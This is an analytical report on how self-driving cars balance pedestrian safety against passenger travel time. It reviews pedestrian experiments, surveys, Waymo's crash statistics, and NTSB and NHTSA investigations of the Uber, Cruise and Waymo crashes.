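Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested Sequential Chicken with 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a passenger on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. The volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to a similar degree. While the vehicle and a volunteer were on course to meet, the vehicle chose full or half speed at random every half second, with probabilities from the model. The passenger held a switch that stopped the vehicle when released.

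The chance that a pedestrian had given way rose from almost zero at 4 metres from the meeting point to nearly 100% close to it, much as the model predicts. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments, but this is weak evidence of how assertive people are. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the pedestrian lost, which kept the contests close and pulled the result towards 50%.

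The model fitted best when it treated a conflict as only as bad for the pedestrian as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox point out that for a real collision, the figure would be more like millions of seconds. At 0.2 m/s the vehicle could hardly hurt anyone, and the model also counts a near miss as a conflict. Camara and Fox describe earlier experiments in which the estimate was also about 3 seconds when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, but close to infinite in virtual reality with a simulated vehicle. The value seems to depend mostly on the set-up, so a developer couldn't use any of these estimates to predict behaviour on a street.

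Three emergency stops came closest to the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted. The volunteers involved all said they had deliberately tested the person holding the switch and would have been less aggressive without someone there to stop the vehicle. But these were three stops in 540 crossings, under conditions that made a collision nearly harmless.

Soni and Fox didn't include a vehicle that always gave way, so their experiment can't show whether people would push in front of one more often. They also don't report whether the volunteers grew bolder over the 20 crossings, and the changing start position would have made any trend harder to detect. A much larger experiment might be necessary. Researchers would need about 2,300 encounters with each type of vehicle to reliably detect a doubling in the share of pedestrians who step out from 1% to 2%, and more if the encounters all involved the same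 few people.

### Whether people cross more in front of automated cars

Surveys reach more people, but their results conflict. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. They also trusted automated vehicles more and considered them less risky. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians were more cautious with automated vehicles in all but one scenario. The researchers suggest that people in that scenario may have expected an automated vehicle to follow traffic rules more strictly.

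Trust may explain some of the difference. *Wait or cross?* also describes a survey by Feng and colleagues, who showed virtual traffic videos to 589 people in China. Those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross, while a faster or closer vehicle made people more likely to wait. Millard-Ball's argument depends on pedestrians being confident that the car will stop, and many people who have never encountered one may not be. If so, pedestrians who are cautious now could still exploit these cars later, after watching them stop many times. The surveys can't test this because each records people's intentions only once.

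*A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (2026) provides a little evidence on repeated encounters. An eHMI is an external display that shows pedestrians what a car is doing or about to do. When the car kept a constant speed, participants apparently chose to cross in 262 of 640 trials with a 2.5-second gap and in 417 of 640 with a 5-second gap. The paper calls these decisions not to cross, but that would mean people were more willing to cross with the shorter gap, so it looks like a slip. Gap size affected participants' decisions more than any feature of the display did.

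The researchers found no significant changes over the weeks of the experiment in the several display conditions they checked. This is weak evidence against the idea that people quickly become bolder. But the car slowed down in only some trials, so participants had no reason to conclude that it would always stop. The simulated pedestrians described earlier did become less hesitant when they continued training among cars that yielded more often.

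Camara and Fox cite stronger support from outside the laboratory, including a questionnaire and an analysis of video. They conclude that pedestrians "may take advantage" of a car's caution once they understand it. Soni and Fox state more firmly that people quickly learn they can push in front. The weaker wording better fits the evidence from these experiments and surveys. Some people will exploit a vehicle they expect to stop, but it isn't clear how many, or whether the number grows with experience.

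A car's caution can also endanger the pedestrian. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) uses virtual reality to study a two-lane, one-way road without signals. Two automated trucks approach in the near lane at 50 km/h, start braking 23 metres from the pedestrian and stop for her. They block her view of another vehicle in the far lane, which approaches at the same speed and may or may not yield. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, that vehicle would need about 21 metres to stop. If it hit her, the trucks' safety records would show no collision, even though their stopping had encouraged her to cross.

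Virtual reality lets researchers study such cases without hurting anyone, but the people in these experiments often differ from those most at risk. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), another virtual-reality study of multi-lane streets, mainly tested young university students who crossed alone and repeated similar trials. The paper notes that children and older people may behave differently, and that other pedestrians affect what a person does. For example, a group of children outside a school may follow whoever steps out first.

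### Sharing small risks with other road users

A car that gives pedestrians more room or time may expose its passenger to some danger or delay. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany how a car should distribute small risks. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move the car left or right with a 99-position slider.

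The researchers told participants that a collision was very unlikely, but that moving the car closer to either neighbour made hitting that neighbour more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, so a participant who cared only about avoiding crashes would have left the car there. In some versions the self-driving car was empty, and in others participants imagined riding in it.

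With one person in each neighbouring car, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly midway between the two. When one car held more people, they moved the self-driving car away from it and closer to the other. The shift was small, at about two slider positions for each step of imbalance when the self-driving car was empty and 1.6 when the participant was inside, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who imagined themselves as passengers therefore accepted slightly more danger to move the risk away from the fuller car.

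Participants seem to have understood that the passenger's own risk was lowest in the middle, since 92% of the 108 who took part in a follow-up said so. But they accepted a small risk only by moving a slider, which put them in no danger, and they may have wanted to appear generous.

The result also raises the problem of consent that Goodall found in the patent on lane position, because participants shifted risk towards the person travelling alone, who had no say in it.

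The pictures showed cars and sometimes a cyclist, but no pedestrians. Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference could be due to chance. Every collision was fatal to everyone, so the cyclist was no more vulnerable than anybody else, whereas on a real street a pedestrian faces nearly all of the danger. Slowing down beside the parked cars also delays passengers by seconds rather than endangering them, which they may find easier to accept, but Krügel and Uhl didn't ask about delay.

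### Why answers about unavoidable deaths differ

Many surveys instead ask whom a car should kill when somebody is certain to die. Such surveys gave rise to what Bonnefon and colleagues in 2016 called the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles. People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. If buyers act on that preference, manufacturers have a reason to sell cars that behave in ways most people think are wrong.

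Later experiments found a similar conflict between roles. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, had participants judge such cases as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Their choices depended strongly on their role, and they tended to protect themselves even when another choice would clearly save more lives. As the number of lives at stake rose, more participants chose to save the larger group. A further experiment found that the results weren't explained by people just giving answers that sounded good.

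Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between passengers and observers, so the size of the risk may matter. A person who refuses certain death may still accept a tiny increase in danger to benefit someone else. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) partly supports this, because participants were more likely to save the pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk of injury was higher. That risk generally didn't have to be as high as the driver's before people chose to save the pedestrians. But the studies used different questions and pictures, so the amount of risk may not be the only reason their results differ.

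Dilemmas and everyday driving are related because even a tiny risk, repeated across a whole fleet, will eventually kill somebody. But Krügel and Uhl object that a dilemma only involves choosing how severe a collision will be, whereas everyday driving also affects how likely one is. Somebody could refuse to ride in a car that would swerve into a tunnel wall to save a child and still be happy for it to drive past a school at 20 km/h.

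*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) reports that survey participants most often wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. This is fairly close to ordinary caution, but it is a preference about the last second before a crash, and developers can't use it to decide how fast the car should be going beforehand.

### Accepting a slower trip

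*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) recommended that researchers move on to more practical conflicts, such as how fast a car should go when its passenger has a serious medical condition or a connection to catch. These examples are much closer to the case of a passenger who is late for work, because going faster saves the passenger time but increases the risk to other people.

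People's answers may depend on whether researchers ask about a rule for every car or about a personal purchase. Someone could sincerely say yes to "Should self-driving cars slow down near schools?" and no to "Would you choose a company whose cars take a minute longer?", because a common rule delays everyone equally and protects children from all the cars, while a single passenger's choice affects only one car. A speed limit for self-driving cars near schools would remove most of that conflict, since no company could then win customers by driving faster there.

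The length of the delay and the reason for it would also matter. Twelve seconds on the school street would fall within the normal variation between trips, and a passenger might not notice them. Four minutes of stopping for people who could have waited might be harder to tolerate, even if the car lost no more time per pedestrian. Surveys usually describe the reason for a delay clearly, but a passenger in a stopped car may not be able to see why it has stopped.

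A stated preference is therefore weak evidence of what people would buy. An operator could get better evidence by offering passengers a cautious and a standard setting at the same price, both within the same limit on pedestrian risk, and recording which they chose and how often they rode again. It would have to tell passengers the real difference in arrival time before each trip and track the same people for months, including on mornings when they were late.

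## Fleet records: pedestrian injuries, travel time and driving style

Robotaxis carry passengers on streets they share with pedestrians, so fleet records could show how many pedestrian injuries cautious driving prevents and how much it delays passengers. Waymo publishes the most useful records. It publicly reports how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, and other American operators don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Nobody can calculate a crash rate without that mileage.

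### Pedestrian injuries per mile

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, set out the method in a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each type with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its safety page. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with these results for crashes in which anybody was hurt:

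| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| All types | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |

Waymo's cars therefore had one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, and human drivers would have had one per 2.9 million. Waymo marks the difference as statistically significant but doesn't report a confidence interval for pedestrians alone. A standard calculation for rare events gives a rough interval. Seven crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4 over that distance, so the true reduction is probably between 84% and 97%, if the human figure is right.

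The result has been stable lately. In the previous edition, which ran to March 2026, Waymo reported 6 pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 81 expected from human drivers. Over the next 51 million miles, Waymo had one more, while the number expected from human drivers rose by 12. The extra mileage matters because the peer-reviewed study covered only 56.7 million miles. At the latest rates, human drivers would have about 19 such crashes over that distance and Waymo one or two.

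### How the human benchmark works

Waymo estimates the 93 expected crashes in several steps. It starts with police crash records and state figures for miles driven in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two cars collide, police record one crash, but two drivers have crashed. The national rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number would make human drivers look much safer than they are. The choice presumably matters little for pedestrian crashes, since most involve only one vehicle.

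The next step adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers have 1 pedestrian crash per million miles downtown and 0.2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.36. If robotaxis do three fifths of their driving downtown, a fair comparison is with human drivers who do the same, and they would average 0.68. Waymo makes this adjustment for many small areas. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

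Finally, Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that, according to federal estimates, are never reported to the police. This step is the most open to doubt, because the estimate is national and covers injury crashes of every kind, and people may well be more likely to call the police when a car hits a pedestrian. Without the correction, the expected number of crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% fewer.

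The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if the Waymo car made contact. Like the safety records of the automated trucks described earlier, it would miss a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian the Waymo car had stopped for.

### Outside checks and company data

Waymo is reporting on its own product, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators of driverless cars to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo also publishes the list of crashes it used, so others can repeat the calculation.

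Waymo would have to have left out a large share of its pedestrian injury crashes to change this result substantially. If it had reported only half of them, the reduction would still be 85%. For the reduction to fall to 50%, about 40 crashes would have to be unreported.

IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives their rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. IIHS didn't announce a separate result for pedestrians.

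The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers only injuries, spans a longer period and includes its adjustment for location. These differences may explain most of the gap between the two San Francisco figures.

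IIHS isn't entirely independent of Waymo. Its chief research officer endorses the company's openness on Waymo's safety page, and IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Still, IIHS criticises the federal reporting system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them. Insurance claims are another check, since the injured person usually makes the claim. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models. So the advantage isn't mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer.

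### Easy roads, rare deaths and city totals

Quartz (2026) reports two further objections from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The adjustment for location partly answers the first objection for the cities in the data. None of those cities gets much snow, so the evidence doesn't cover conditions such as those on a Minneapolis school street in January.

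The second objection is stronger. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Suppose one in fifty of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have been fatal, an invented figure but not an absurd one for city speeds. Human drivers would then have killed about two pedestrians over the same distance. An equally deadly fleet would have killed no pedestrians about 15% of the time, so a record of no pedestrian deaths would be only weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The results for serious injuries are more informative. Waymo had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, including people in vehicles, where human drivers would have had 58.

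The benchmark is also limited because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. This makes the figures hard to apply to Britain's standard, which is based on careful and competent drivers. A 93% reduction against the average is so large that Waymo probably beats careful drivers too, at least on pedestrian injuries, but the data can't confirm this.

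City injury totals are a poor test of robotaxi safety. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 87 pedestrian injury crashes in five areas over several years, and one city's share of those would be hard to find among the nearly 3,000 traffic injuries San Francisco counts each year. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) uses such totals to argue that injuries haven't fallen in cities with robotaxis. It reports a 2.6% rise in San Francisco from 2023 to 2025, but its own counts of 2,896 and 2,907 give a rise of 0.4%.

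The objection does raise the question of what the robotaxi trips replaced, which crash rates don't measure. Pedestrians are safer when a robotaxi trip replaces a human-driven one, but a trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds a car to the street, as does a robotaxi driving empty to its next passenger. On the pedestrian figures, the fleet causes net harm if fewer than about one in thirteen of its miles replaces a human-driven mile, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. Waymo is therefore probably right that the extra driving won't cause more harm overall, but it uses the wrong threshold when it says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased.

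### Harms that don't appear as crashes

Safety advocates also call the data incomplete, Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Injury counts leave out near misses with pedestrians and violations of rules that protect children. For example, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas at least 19 times in one school year, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

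The count doesn't record impact speed either. Waymo publishes a chart of how many of its collisions were very gentle, but the chart leaves out collisions with pedestrians. Waymo says the robotaxi that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her. The table would look the same if it had hit her at 17 mph.

Autonomous cars can also harm people in the traffic behind them. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, clusters of Waymo cars stood still at junctions. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, explains that the cars treated each junction as a four-way stop when the traffic lights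 went dark. Drivers at a four-way stop have to judge when it is their turn, which is easy with three other cars but much harder in a city-wide jam.

Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports that Waymo cars blocked junctions and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours. Both incidents look like freezing, although nobody has shown that a rule about pedestrians caused either.

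Caution could also lead to rear-end crashes if human drivers don't expect a robotaxi to stop. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement in the table. In IIHS's study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. One would expect this difference, because a car can control its own following distance but not that of the vehicle behind it. The figures give no sign that stopping for pedestrians has made Waymo's cars more likely to be hit from behind than cars driven by humans.

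### The missing trip times

None of this shows how long passengers spent in the car. Waymo's safety page offers data files on miles, crashes and locations but not on trip times or speeds, and IIHS compares crashes per mile. These sources therefore cover only the safety side of the trade-off between pedestrian safety and progress.

The missing travel-time figure could change how the safety record looks. Suppose a robotaxi took 10 seconds longer per mile than a human driver. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 750,000 hours of vehicle time. This comes to about 8,700 hours, or about a year, for each of the 87 pedestrian injury crashes avoided, or about 37 days for each of the 841 injury crashes of all kinds avoided. Many people would accept either trade-off, but they would need to know whether the delay was 10 seconds per mile, or 2, or 40.

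A useful comparison would send a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi between the same two points at the same time, and would record the wait separately from the ride. Even then, a slower robotaxi ride wouldn't necessarily reflect caution around pedestrians, because Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit and many human drivers exceed it. On three miles of clear road with no pedestrians and a 35 mph limit, a driver who does 40 arrives 39 seconds earlier than a car traveling at the limit.

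The choice of roads can affect travel time far more than either. Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026 after some of them had driven into construction zones, and it had not resumed freeway service when The Next Web published *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* in June. A 12-mile trip takes 13 minutes at 55 mph and 29 minutes at 25 mph. A car would have to slow down on nearly 80 streets like the one beside the school to lose the same 16 minutes. A passenger who compared arrival times that month would mainly have seen the effect of losing freeways, and would have learned almost nothing about how the car treats pedestrians.

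### Crosswalks where the car goes first

Waymo's cars don't always give way to pedestrians, though the crash record might suggest they do. In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested them at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He would step off the kerb, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in a single week he recorded more than a dozen cars that didn't. The road has a speed limit of 35 mph (Pixel Envy, *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*).

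Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports Waymo's reply that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian means to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if the cars beside them aren't yielding. Fowler answered that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

A person who steps off the kerb in front of a car travelling at 35 mph will pause until she is sure it is stopping. If the car treats the pause as a sign that she isn't crossing, each has predicted the other's behaviour correctly, and the car goes first every time. Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians would become bolder depended on cars giving way, and at this crosswalk the car often didn't.

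Waymo's point about the neighbouring lane is stronger, because stopping there could create the same danger as the automated trucks did. But it would be a better argument for slowing down early, which also warns the drivers behind, than for driving past.

A car that gives way by braking gently from 35 mph to a stop and then accelerating back loses about 9 seconds, plus the time it stands still. Driving past a dozen people who wanted to cross would save its passengers a combined two minutes or more, but would leave those people waiting on the kerb.

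Fowler's recordings show repeated failures but don't compare them with those of human drivers at the same crosswalk, who may well have been worse. NBC News' *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks* has the same limitation. It describes interviews with 30 school crossing guards in San Francisco, nearly a quarter of whom reported a close call with a Waymo. One of them, Theresa Dorn, counted three in a year. Guards are experienced observers, and they work on the kind of street where children are most at risk. But they see far more human-driven cars than robotaxis, so a fair comparison would need the number of close calls per hundred cars of each kind.

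### Turning the driving style up

Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025. Late that year, it told the Wall Street Journal that it needed a more confident driving style to expand in streets as busy as San Francisco's. The reason makes sense, because an overly cautious car in heavy traffic delays everybody behind it as well as its passenger. The change also means that the published totals in the fleet's pedestrian record combine at least two driving styles.

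The crash figures can't yet show whether the change in driving style put pedestrians at more risk. The fleet had one pedestrian injury crash in the 51 million miles it drove in the quarter between the last two editions. It would have averaged 1.3 at the old rate and 2.6 if the change had doubled that rate. But even at the doubled rate, a fleet would have one or none about 25% of the time, so the figures don't rule out a doubling. Detecting one reliably would take roughly 400 million miles in the new style, which is more than Waymo's cars had driven in their whole history.

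Tesla lets customers make this choice through speed profiles in its driver-assistance software, which a human driver must supervise at all times. In October 2025 the company brought back a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next setting down, Hurry. NHTSA said that it was gathering information from Tesla and that the driver remained responsible for obeying the law. That puts the burden on a driver who has chosen faster driving and would have very little time to correct the car if a child ran out from behind a van.

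People choose their driving profile, so differences in crash rates between profiles may not come from driving style alone, even though all the profiles use the same software. Someone who picks Mad Max may be younger, later for work or on an emptier road than someone who picks a gentler setting, and any of these could change the crash rate by itself.

### Why one rule can't be separated from the rest

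The same difficulty applies to the whole 93% reduction, because the fleet record can't show how much of it comes from putting pedestrians ahead of progress. Waymo cars also avoid the risks of drunk or texting drivers, have sensors facing in every direction, keep to the speed limit, and can request human advice in confusing situations. Suppose these advantages alone would remove 90 of every 100 pedestrian injury crashes. A rule about slowing down beside parked vans would then need to prevent only 3 of the remaining 10 to reach 93%. If the other advantages removed 93, the rule would have prevented nothing, and the passengers it delayed would have lost time for no benefit.

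An operator could separate them by running two versions of the software on the same streets in the same weeks, randomly assigning one to each car. If trip times typically vary by about five minutes, roughly 10,000 trips with each version would be enough to detect a 12-second difference, and a large fleet could complete those in days. Detecting an effect on injuries would still take hundreds of millions of miles. Until then, the operator would have to rely on measures based on more frequent events, such as how often cars brake hard near pedestrians or stop for people at crosswalks.

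## Official investigations: Tempe, San Francisco, Santa Monica and Austin

An investigation into a single event can sometimes isolate the effect of one rule, which fleet totals can't do. Investigators can obtain the car's logs, which record what the software detected, predicted and did, and they can ask the company why it designed the software that way. Two federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, without assigning blame. NHTSA, the regulator, investigates defects and can press for a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update.

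Both agencies open investigations after something goes wrong, and their files leave out the trips on which the same rule did no harm or prevented it. A case can therefore show how a rule contributed to an injury, but not how often it would do so or whether the rule was worth having. Uber's test cars, for example, had driven one route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash.

In all four cases below, a rule about movement, comfort or traffic flow may have taken priority over a pedestrian's safety. The evidence is strongest for Austin, where Waymo itself identified the rule. Passengers' hurry explains very little, since the cars in Tempe and Santa Monica carried no passengers, and neither did the car in the best-documented Austin incident.

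### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

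| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Would stay where it was |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown | Would stay still, or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still, then ride along the next lane |
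| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator took the wheel |

For most of those seconds, the software failed to predict her path correctly. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

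That left 1.2 seconds, and Uber's emergency rule delayed braking for one of them. The rule applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a rate called jerk). The software then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the car braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber didn't design the system to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

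The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how this affected the crash. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second suppression began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 30 mph instead of 39. The impact speed would still have been that high because the jerk limit makes braking build up slowly. With the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 22 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curves, the risk of death falls from roughly a third at 39 mph to under 2% at 22 mph. Without the suppression and with the looser jerk limit, she might well have been injured rather than killed.

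Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because of false alarms, in which the system detects a hazard that isn't there and makes an extreme manoeuvre. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who put more weight on passenger comfort. He argued that cautious software is safer but often brakes unnecessarily, which passengers find unpleasant, and reported that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year.

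The official record only partly supports the comfort explanation. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before the crash. Needless hard braking is also a safety problem, because the driver behind may not stop in time. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB findings support a narrower explanation, that for one second Uber prioritized avoiding false alarms over braking for a probable collision and relied on the operator to intervene.

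The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve would have stopped in time.

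Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could also have intervened, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brake module couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. Comfort and progress don't seem to have influenced the decision. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

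By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the radar frequency and kept Volvo's system switched on. It had also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and made the software consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but its cars were then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph.

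In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car could then have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², far too gently to count as emergency braking. Better prediction would therefore have saved her even with the suppression still in place, so the suppression, though dangerous, was probably not the main defect.

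### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

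Pulling over after a minor collision keeps a car from blocking traffic, including ambulances, and makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit it. Cruise's software determined whether to stay put or pull over based on the type of collision it detected. In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said the software had misclassified this collision as a side impact and so had directed the car to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's legs were still visible to one camera but that the software was no longer tracking her.

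Nobody has shown that Cruise put traffic flow ahead of the safety of a person its software had detected under the car. The car was supposed to clear the road unless the software found a reason to stay, and the software failed to detect the person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Moving with a person underneath is a far worse mistake than staying put after a harmless scrape. If staying put delays 20 people by five minutes each, the delay costs about $22 at the federal values quoted earlier. Avoiding that delay would justify moving only if the chance of killing somebody underneath was below about 1 in 420,000. This leaves out the danger of a second crash, which is the best argument for clearing the road. Even so, moving would require near certainty that nobody was underneath, and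 there was no basis for that after a pedestrian had just disappeared in front of the car.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that a car would remain stationary after a similar collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a comparable risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how hard it is to estimate frequency from a single event.

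The case also shows how much investigators depend on what a company gives them. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and said that the company hadn't at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its early report to NHTSA, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. If the dragging had stayed out of the record, investigators would have seen only a car that braked for a woman someone else had hit, and they would have had no reason to examine the rule about pulling over.

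### Santa Monica, 2026: fast reactions and appropriate caution

The Santa Monica collision closely resembles the school street case. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left at the corner and drove away empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last one and hurried across the road through the gap between it and the large SUV ahead. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, causing minor injuries.

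NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the street slightly differently. It reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Whether the vehicles were parked or queuing, a careful driver would have expected children to get out of them at that time of day.

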